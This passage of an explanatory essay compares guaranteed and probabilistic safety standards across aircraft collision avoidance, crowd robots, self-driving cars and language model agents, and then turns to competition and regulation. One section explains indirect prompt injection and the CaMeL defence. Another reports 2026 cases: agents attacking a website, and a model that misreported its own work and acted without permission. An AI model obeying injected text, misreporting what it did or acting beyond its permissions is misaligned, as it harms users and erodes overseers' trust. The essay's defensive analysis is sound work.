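$$C\,(p_0-p_1)>c$$

If $C$ is 10,000 times $c$, the advisory has to lower the risk by more than one in 10,000. When the aircraft are so close that neither climbing nor descending would help, $p_0$ equals $p_1$ and ACAS X may issue no advisory, however high the risk. It may also delay an advisory when the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, because a few seconds later it will be clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below.

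Engineers still added some strict rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first of nine versions of the system reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The engineers then raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which prohibited a second reversal instead of only discouraging it.

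### Collision risk and unnecessary alerts

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system in use divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated it from millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of American radar data.

| Near collisions, as a share of those expected without any system | TCAS | ACAS X |
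|---|---|---|
| The system failed to prevent them | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| The system caused them | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

(The two TCAS figures add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the total given in the source.) For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. About 8 of those 15 happen only because a pilot followed the system's advice. A rule that no advisory may ever cause a near collision would therefore ban both systems and bring back all 1,000 near collisions.

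ACAS X also gave fewer alerts than TCAS. Holland and colleagues reported 59% fewer in their summary and 50% fewer in the body of the paper. They also found 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that require a climb or a descent. Pilots who get too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in American data came during normal operations, and about half came from aircraft keeping a planned vertical distance of 500 feet. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X doesn't.

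ACAS X could both lower the risk and interrupt pilots less because the TCAS rules offered neither a guarantee nor the best possible average. The TCAS rules were also hard to improve. Revising them to version 7.1 took nearly six years, even though the changes were few. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the revision lowered the risk ratio from 1.61% to 1.59% when both pilots follow their advisories, with larger gains in some other cases. Kochenderfer and colleagues could compute a new ACAS X table in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, though tuning the costs took fifteen months.

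A later European comparison found a smaller gain in safety. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, increased the safety benefit by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47% when one pilot didn't. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. The two studies' safety figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one used European rather than American traffic and a newer version of ACAS X, but both found fewer collisions and fewer alerts.

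In the European results, TCAS issued an advisory in 97% of very close encounters and ACAS Xa in only 85%. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and the simulations found that omitting these advisories did not reduce safety. TCAS also did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa because it was safer overall, though it would have failed a standard that required it to be at least as safe as TCAS in every class of encounter.

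Whether the other aircraft is equipped and whether the pilots respond can matter more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS lowers the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond. Equipping the second aircraft therefore lowers the risk by a further factor of nearly 8, while replacing TCAS with ACAS X lowered it by a factor of 2.4 in simulations by Holland and colleagues.

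Rates this low are difficult to measure. If the probability of a near collision is one in a billion, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters, or sample more of the dangerous ones and correct for the oversampling. The ACAS Xa team also flew 279 scripted encounters during development, and the aircraft stayed safely apart in all of them. The flights showed whether the simulator was realistic and how pilots reacted to the advice, but they couldn't establish a collision rate.

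Regulators accepted this kind of evidence. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a change to the international standards for civil aviation, makes ACAS X an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the two as the only collision avoidance systems mandated in Europe. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, though better air traffic control and training also contributed to this low rate. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, the first such accident worldwide in nine years, even though TCAS performed as intended.

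### Checking the advice in every situation

A risk ratio is an average, so it can hide situations where the advice is bad. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such situations in a development version of ACAS X. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which no near collision can occur if the pilot follows that advisory. They proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Then they compared the regions with the table's advice at each of its 648.6 billion grid points.

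The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn. It also assumes that the pilot reacts within a fixed delay and then accelerates at no less than a stated rate. Within these limits, the analysis covers the worst case. For example, the pilot may climb or descend during the delay with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity, and the region has to be safe in either case.

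With a three-second delay, the comparison found counterexamples at 2.3% of the grid points, or about 15 billion. At these points the table's advice could end in a near collision, and a different advisory would have been better. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory would have been safe. The 2.3% also doesn't measure how often pilots get bad advice, because the grid is finer where aircraft are close together and the count gives situations that almost never arise the same weight as common ones.

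In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, the aircraft would cross altitudes after 12 seconds and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off. The other aircraft then descends to the same altitude, and they nearly collide about 20 seconds later. Much of the problem came from how the table estimated the horizontal timing of the encounter, and the developers began to improve that estimate after seeing the result.

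Some of the 15 billion counterexamples are false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, while ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a looser test, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still make the encounter safe. A classical shield uses the same test when it allows any action that leaves a safe way to continue. The extended study also describes a conflict between helping pilots avoid collisions and interrupting them as little as possible. An unpredictable pilot makes it impossible to do both perfectly.

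*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It models the encounter as a game because two well-meaning pilots may still get in each other's way. The model covers more situations, but the advice has to be safe against more possible movements, so fewer positions can qualify as safe.

The 2015 study also suggested ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. One was to check each advisory before the pilot receives it and replace it if it falls outside its safe region and a safe alternative exists. The optimised table would still choose among the safe advisories. The guarantee would cover only encounters that start in a safe region and in which both aircraft fly as the model assumes. For all other encounters, the evidence of safety would still be the risk ratio.

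Other researchers have proved still narrower properties. Some compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network and used verification software to check the network's answers for every input in a range. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. Such a proof rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show how often the aircraft would collide.

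### Robots that freeze in crowds

ACAS X uses a worst-case rule when several aircraft are close at once. For each possible manoeuvre, it finds the lowest expected score against any of the other aircraft, then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest. If two aircraft are equally far away on opposite sides, turning left and turning right may look equally bad, in which case the system advises neither and the pilot flies on. A robot in a crowd stops when every direction looks equally bad.

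Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Suppose the café's robot has to pass a person in a corridor 3 metres wide. Someone in the middle who can walk at 1.5 metres per second could reach either wall within one second. If the robot may not enter any place where the person might be, it has no permitted path past them. When it looks again a second later, the person can still block the corridor, so the robot stays where it is.

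*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls the cause an "uncertainty explosion". The robot makes an overly cautious prediction for each person nearby, and together the predictions cover all the available space. Narrower predictions would help in the corridor but not in a dense crowd, where people might leave no gap wide enough for the robot even if it predicted every path exactly. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so the robot needs a model of how pedestrians will respond to it.

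Using a model in which people step aside for the robot means giving up the worst-case standard, because somebody looking at a phone may not move. Standing still doesn't strictly meet the standard either, since a person can walk into a stationary robot. A designer who wants a guarantee in a crowd has to decide which collisions count, for instance only those that happen while the robot is moving.

Most work on freezing instead aims to make it less frequent. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are heading, marks out the zone where the robot would be likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it. It limits how sharply the robot may turn, because a sudden turn could make the sensors lose sight of nearby obstacles. A second component, trained by reinforcement learning, handles collision avoidance.

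In difficult scenarios, this method reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods and raised the success rate by up to 50%. The tests took place in simulation and on real robots indoors. We can't calculate how often the robot still freezes from the relative reduction alone, because an 80% drop could be from 50 runs in 100 to 10, or from 5 to 1. The method also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid colliding with someone who moves unexpectedly.

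### A guarantee for cars that limits what others may do

Cars have the same difficulty at higher speeds. A self-driving car that allowed for every possible movement of the cars around it could never join a motorway, because any of them might swerve or stop dead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to make a guarantee possible again. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted a minimum standard that every self-driving car must satisfy and that engineers can verify, at a cost low enough for millions of cars.

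RSS gets its guarantee by assuming limits on what other drivers do. The rule for following another car is the simplest example. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time $\rho$, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a$, and it then brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The rule assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than $B$. The smallest safe gap is then

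$$d=\max\left[0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]$$

The first three terms add up to the stopping distance of the car behind. The last term is the distance the car in front covers during the hardest braking assumed.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The smallest safe gap is then about 40 metres. If the car in front could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would grow to about 65 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a full lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 1,020 with the longer one. Assuming a limit on how hard the car in front can brake therefore increases the lane's capacity by more than half.

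$B$ also limits the guarantee, which holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than $B$. If that car has unusually good brakes and slows at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 45 metres, so a car following at the 40 metres required by the rule could hit it. Choosing $B$ is much like deciding which unlikely outcomes to leave out of a planning model. A lower value allows denser traffic, but more drivers will exceed it.

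*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes driving rules as a mixture of obligations and permissions. A car must not drive aggressively, but it may drive assertively, and the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. The permission keeps the car from freezing, because it can move into a gap on the assumption that others will react reasonably. According to the same work, there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. A self-driving car that follows them can still be in a collision when other drivers don't.

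*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes rules that specify little about how to drive and mainly break "safety" down into conditions that someone can check. The same rules can therefore supervise many different driving programs, as a shield can supervise different agents. Collision avoidance is meant to follow from the rules as a mathematical theorem.

In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers give a machine-checked proof of part of this theorem, showing that a car following the rules has no collisions along its line of travel. They also turned the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof, and ran the code in a simulator. Monitors derived from the model measured how closely the simulated cars matched its assumptions. These checks are necessary because a proof about the model applies to a real car only as far as the car behaves like the model. A car that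 misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead can break the rules without detecting it, and only testing can show how often that happens.

### Software agents that read untrusted text

A language model agent can act through software tools, for example by sending an email or editing a file. It also reads webpages, messages and documents that strangers wrote, and some of these may contain instructions the user never gave, which is called indirect prompt injection. A full worst-case standard would require that no text, however worded, could lead the agent to do harm. An agent that had no tools or read only the user's requests would meet this standard, but it wouldn't be very useful.

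A worst-case assumption is fairly realistic here, as it was in Jensen and Veloso's football match, because whoever writes a malicious document chooses the words and can try again if it fails.

One kind of defence is meant to make the model less likely to obey such text, through further training or warnings in its instructions. Developers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent obeyed the text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that these defences have no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

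A low failure rate can also give little protection against repeated attempts. If a defence fails in 1% of cases and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be higher, because the failure rate is measured on a fixed set of test cases and an attacker can look for attacks that work more often.

The other approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't trigger certain actions. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, describes CaMeL's design. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but it has no access to tools. The interpreter,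 which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and add it to the calendar. One model writes the plan: open the email, extract the date, and add it to the calendar. The plan has no payment step, and the separate model that reads the email can't add one, so the agent won't make a payment whatever the email contains.

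The email can still contain a false date. Text that reaches the second model can change the value of a variable, though it can't change the plan. CaMeL limits the damage by labeling each value with where it came from and what the agent may do with it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of policies. A policy might allow the agent to use a date from an email in a calendar entry but not an amount from an email in a payment. If the date is false, the calendar entry will still be wrong, because the policies only control where values may go.

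The guarantee therefore has the same form as the one for cars. It covers only which actions untrusted text can cause and where untrusted values can go, and it assumes that the interpreter works and the policies are sensible. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a weakness in the first assumption. Even in its restricted form, Python has features that make it hard to predict how information will move through a program, which prevents strong guarantees. The paper suggests a stricter language with the labels built into its type system, so that a type checker could detect many violations before the plan runs.

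The loss in performance comes mainly from tasks where the agent can't know the steps until it has read something. If the café owner asks the agent to do the jobs on a list that the manager emailed, the first model has to write the plan without seeing the list. That model could plan for a few likely jobs, but the agent can't just follow the list, because the design prevents it from following instructions in emails. Nearly all such lists are genuine, so most of the work that the design prevents would have done no harm.

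Researchers measured the loss of performance on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks there while task performance stayed comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, and says CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, including one that restricts which tools the agent can use. One possible explanation for the attacks that still succeeded is that some only need to change a value, which CaMeL's guarantee doesn't fully exclude.

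A modest average loss can still be large for some users because the loss depends on the mix of tasks, as does the share of actions that a shield allows. An agent that mostly looks up facts and fills in forms would hardly be affected, while one that mostly handles other people's requests might become nearly useless.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs. The checks include liveness, the requirement that something the user needs eventually happens. The policies set an avoidance goal, which a plan could satisfy by never calling a tool, and liveness adds a reach goal.

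What the guarantee covers also matters when agents work together, because hostile text that one agent reads may end up in data that another uses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies how to secure a system of agents against this. A designer who has protected one agent still has to determine which of its outputs the others may trust.

Developers can combine the two approaches. CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so it can surround a model that has been trained to resist hostile text. The fixed plan then limits which actions such text can cause, and the training may make the second model less likely to return a false value. Developers still have to measure how often it returns one, and measure again when attackers change their methods.

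## Whether competition favours probabilistic standards

An agent built like CaMeL refuses some harmless tasks that a rival with looser defences would complete. This suggests that competition will push developers away from guarantees. Customers see each refusal but not the harm it prevented, so they gradually move to the rival, and the developer offering the guarantee has to relax it or lose business.

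### A guarantee that costs 20 tasks in 100

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a developer's agent completes 70% of its tasks, refuses the rest and never causes harm. A rival's agent completes 90% but occasionally fails harmfully. A completed task is worth $1 and a harmful failure costs $10,000.

The rival's agent produces work worth 20 cents more per task. If it fails harmfully with probability $p$ on each task, the average harm per task is $10{,}000\,p$ dollars. The extra work is worth more than the average harm if $p$ is below $0.20/10{,}000$, or one failure in 50,000 tasks.

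The developer may not pay for all of that harm. If it pays a share $\beta$, accepting the risk is profitable when

$$p<\frac{0.20}{10{,}000\,\beta}$$

A developer that pays a tenth therefore profits at any failure rate below one in 5,000. The table gives the results for a million tasks, assuming the developer's revenue equals the value of the work.

| Harmful failures | Value of extra work | Cost of harm | Net gain for everyone together | Net gain for a developer that pays a tenth |
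|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | −$300,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,800,000 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $10,000,000 | −$9,800,000 | −$800,000 |

At failure rates below one in 50,000, the rival's agent is more profitable and better overall. Rates between one in 50,000 and one in 5,000 are the problem, because the developer then makes money from an agent that does more harm than good.

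The pressure also depends on how much work the guarantee prevents. If the guaranteed agent completed 88% of tasks instead of 70%, the rival's risk would be worth taking only if it failed less than once in 500,000 tasks. CaMeL lost comparatively little usefulness on test tasks, which favours guarantees. People can also narrow the gap by doing the tasks the guaranteed agent refuses. If a person can do each one safely for 50 cents, the agent's disadvantage falls from 20 cents to 10, and the break-even failure rate falls to one in 100,000.

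### What customers can see

Customers who bore the harm and knew the failure rate would choose correctly without any help, but customers usually can't learn the rate from experience. Suppose a customer has 1,000 tasks a month and the rival's agent fails harmfully once in 20,000 tasks. The rival's agent leaves 100 tasks a month undone, while the guaranteed agent leaves 300. A harmful failure happens about once in 20 months, and the customer has a 55% chance of getting through a year without one.

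On average, the failures cost this customer $500 a month and the extra work is worth $200, so the guaranteed agent is the better choice. But over a single year, more than half of such customers would find that the other agent looked better. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in 50,000, the customer would need about 150,000 tasks without a failure, which would take twelve and a half years. A score that counts only completed tasks can also favour the worse agent, and such a score helped FF-Replan win planning competitions.

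A failure that becomes public can have the opposite effect, because many customers may leave at once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this possibility with two competing teams. In each round, the teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions is faster. With some probability its carelessness is discovered, nobody adopts its product, and it earns nothing.

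If the careless team is twice as fast as a careful rival, it gets two thirds of the market instead of half. When precautions cost nothing and there is no prize for finishing first, a team earns less by being careless than by being careful once the chance of exposure in a round exceeds 25%. Costly precautions or a large prize would raise that threshold. So publicity can protect guarantees, but only if careless developers have a substantial chance of getting caught.

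### Making someone pay for the failures

Courts can close the gap between the harm an agent causes and the harm its developer pays for. Under strict liability, a developer compensates victims whether or not it was careless. It then pays the full $10,000, which gives it a reason to stop at one failure in 50,000.

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it didn't take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The guarantee costs 20 cents a task, so leaving it out is negligent if more than one task in 50,000 would fail without it. Both legal rules therefore lead to the same threshold as adding up the benefits and harms.

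In practice a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent, sue and win. If only one victim in ten manages this, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm, which moves its threshold to one in 5,000.

Insurance helps with the customer's problem of never seeing a failure, because it turns a rare loss into a regular bill. The customer with 1,000 tasks a month would have to pay at least $500 a month to insure the agent that fails once in 20,000, and could immediately see that the extra work wasn't worth it. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would receive about 50 claims a month, so it could estimate the failure rate much faster than a single customer could. The estimate might soon become inaccurate, though, because developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and the agent may then fail at a different rate.

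A regulator could remove the rival's advantage by requiring every developer to offer the guarantee. Customers would still lose 20 tasks in 100, but no developer would lose customers to a less careful competitor under the same law. However, regulators depend on accurate information from the companies they regulate. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to deaths.

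Some customers will want a guarantee even if no law requires one. If a failure costs $10, the riskier agent is the better choice up to one failure in 50 tasks. For a hospital where a failure costs $1 million, it is the better choice only up to one failure in 5 million. At one failure in a million, the hospital would lose an average of $1 per task to failures. After subtracting the riskier agent's 20-cent advantage, the hospital should be willing to pay up to 80 cents more per task for the guaranteed agent. A market with both kinds of customer can support both kinds of agent, and competition then splits the market instead of moving all of it towards risk.

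### When failures come together

A failure rate that looks tiny to one customer can cause harm every day across a large market. At 100 million tasks a day, one failure in 50,000 means 2,000 failures a day. The extra work is worth $20 million and the harm costs $20 million, so the two balance as they do for a single task. But a small company whose agent fails twice a week may never face a lawsuit, while 2,000 victims a day would draw attention from courts, newspapers and legislators.

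This assumes failures are independent. Copies of one agent share the same flaws, so one attack or faulty update could affect every user at once. Suppose that each day there is a one in 50,000 chance that all 100 million tasks fail, and that otherwise none do. The average harm is still $20 million a day, but it now comes from a single loss of $1 trillion about once every 137 years.

Liability and insurance both work badly against such a loss. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay only a tenth of it before going bankrupt, even if a court held the developer responsible for all of it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. An insurer can't spread the loss among its customers because they would all claim on the same day. The developer would also have a 93% chance of operating for ten years without such a loss, and during that time it would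 look safer than a rival with occasional small failures.

Compensation is also of little use when nothing can reverse the harm, as with the dead ends in planning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to prepare in advance for risks that meet several criteria, including being severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is stricter than ordinary care but still allows some risk to remain.

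### A race for a single prize

The two developers in the worked model compete for customers, and neither gains anything from being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race to build the first powerful AI, where the advantage comes entirely from being first.

In their model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team's AI succeeds. The enmity $e$ measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds.

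Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same $s$, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an average cost of $\varepsilon/n$. No team wants to change its safety level when the two are equal, which gives

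$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety. When $\mu$ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second-strongest, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

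| Teams | Enmity ($e$) | Importance of capability ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising.

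The zeros show that competition alone doesn't force anyone to accept risk. Teams keep complete safety if they would gain too little by giving it up, as the worked model's developers would if keeping the guarantee meant losing hardly any tasks.

The race model describes most markets for agents poorly. It assumes that the race happens once, that only the winner's safety matters and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. When a deployed agent sends somebody's savings to a thief, the developer usually stays in business, so it has less reason to be careful than a team in the race. However, it also has to find customers again next year, which is a reason for care that a team in the race lacks.

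Later models change these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that skips precautions is faster, but it alone risks a setback, and that risk grows with the number of precautions it skips. This is closer to the case of a company that damages its own product or reputation.

Models in which the harm hits everybody give different answers on whether a bigger catastrophe makes developers more careful. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't, and players race as if there were no risk. That makes sense for a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway. If holding back doesn't change the likelihood of a catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the player's decision.

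*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for two firms that can each change speed at any time. When the hazard is low, they race and can't sustain an arrangement to slow down together. At intermediate levels, both racing and slowing down are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Higher hazards, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which attributes this model to Fudenberg and Koh, adds that high risk rules out perpetual racing and that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a slower pace.

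The last point seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. The results probably differ because their teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they can trade for a win. Firms that adjust to each other over time need information to notice that a rival has sped up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. This gives some experimental support to the prediction from mathematical models that weaker teams take more risks, although the participants had much less at stake than a company does.

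### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic had once held back alone. In the summer of 2022, it finished training its first Claude chatbot and decided to continue safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and a race began anyway.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more fully that if one company paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability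 to do safety research.

This is the competition argument in a company's own words, but the change was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Still, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now put no trust in any AI company's safety promises.

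The old pledge wasn't a worst-case standard either. Anthropic says it promised to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" whatever other companies did, although Semafor describes the pledge as requiring certainty that the AI would be safe. The company therefore moved from an unconditional promise about acceptable risk to one that depends on what its rivals do.

OpenAI's decisions later in the year suggest the opposite. After its agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

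In September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

It's hard to tell how much restraint this took. An agent that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The delay was also short, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a newer version of Astra, appeared about seven weeks later, on 17 November.

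The day after news of the shelving, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models and called for developers to work towards safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A safety case can include a mathematical proof but doesn't need one.

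The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases.

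Anthropic then announced a delay of its own on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

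UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time. WPXI reports that, according to the nonprofit METR, Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so investors showed no sign of expecting the delay to make the company lose its place in the market. The rise doesn't prove they valued caution, though. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions unconfirmed rumours over the preceding weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have moved the price.

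Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top". He reports that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies usually become more interested in it. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. But he accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company racing to lead on safety also has to race on capability, which encourages others to speed up.

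These were all decisions about when to train or release a model. None of the companies had to choose between a proven and a probabilistic standard of safety, because none had a proof that its model was safe. The year's events are therefore fair evidence that companies sometimes accept delay and worry about doing so alone, but only indirect evidence about what a developer would do if it could guarantee safety but would lose 20 tasks in 100 by keeping the guarantee.

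### Zero risk and acceptable risk in law

Law can set the same standard for all competitors. The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a standard of acceptable risk, and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

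The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance.

The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and leaves the first judgement to the provider. It also limits the analysis to known or reasonably foreseeable risks, which in effect decides which outcomes the model includes. Some parts of the Act are absolute, such as its ban on certain kinds of social scoring, but they prohibit practices rather than require permitted systems to be free of risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act's Code of Practice similarly has developers set criteria for which risks are acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026)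 published a framework explaining how its practices fit this code and California's law.

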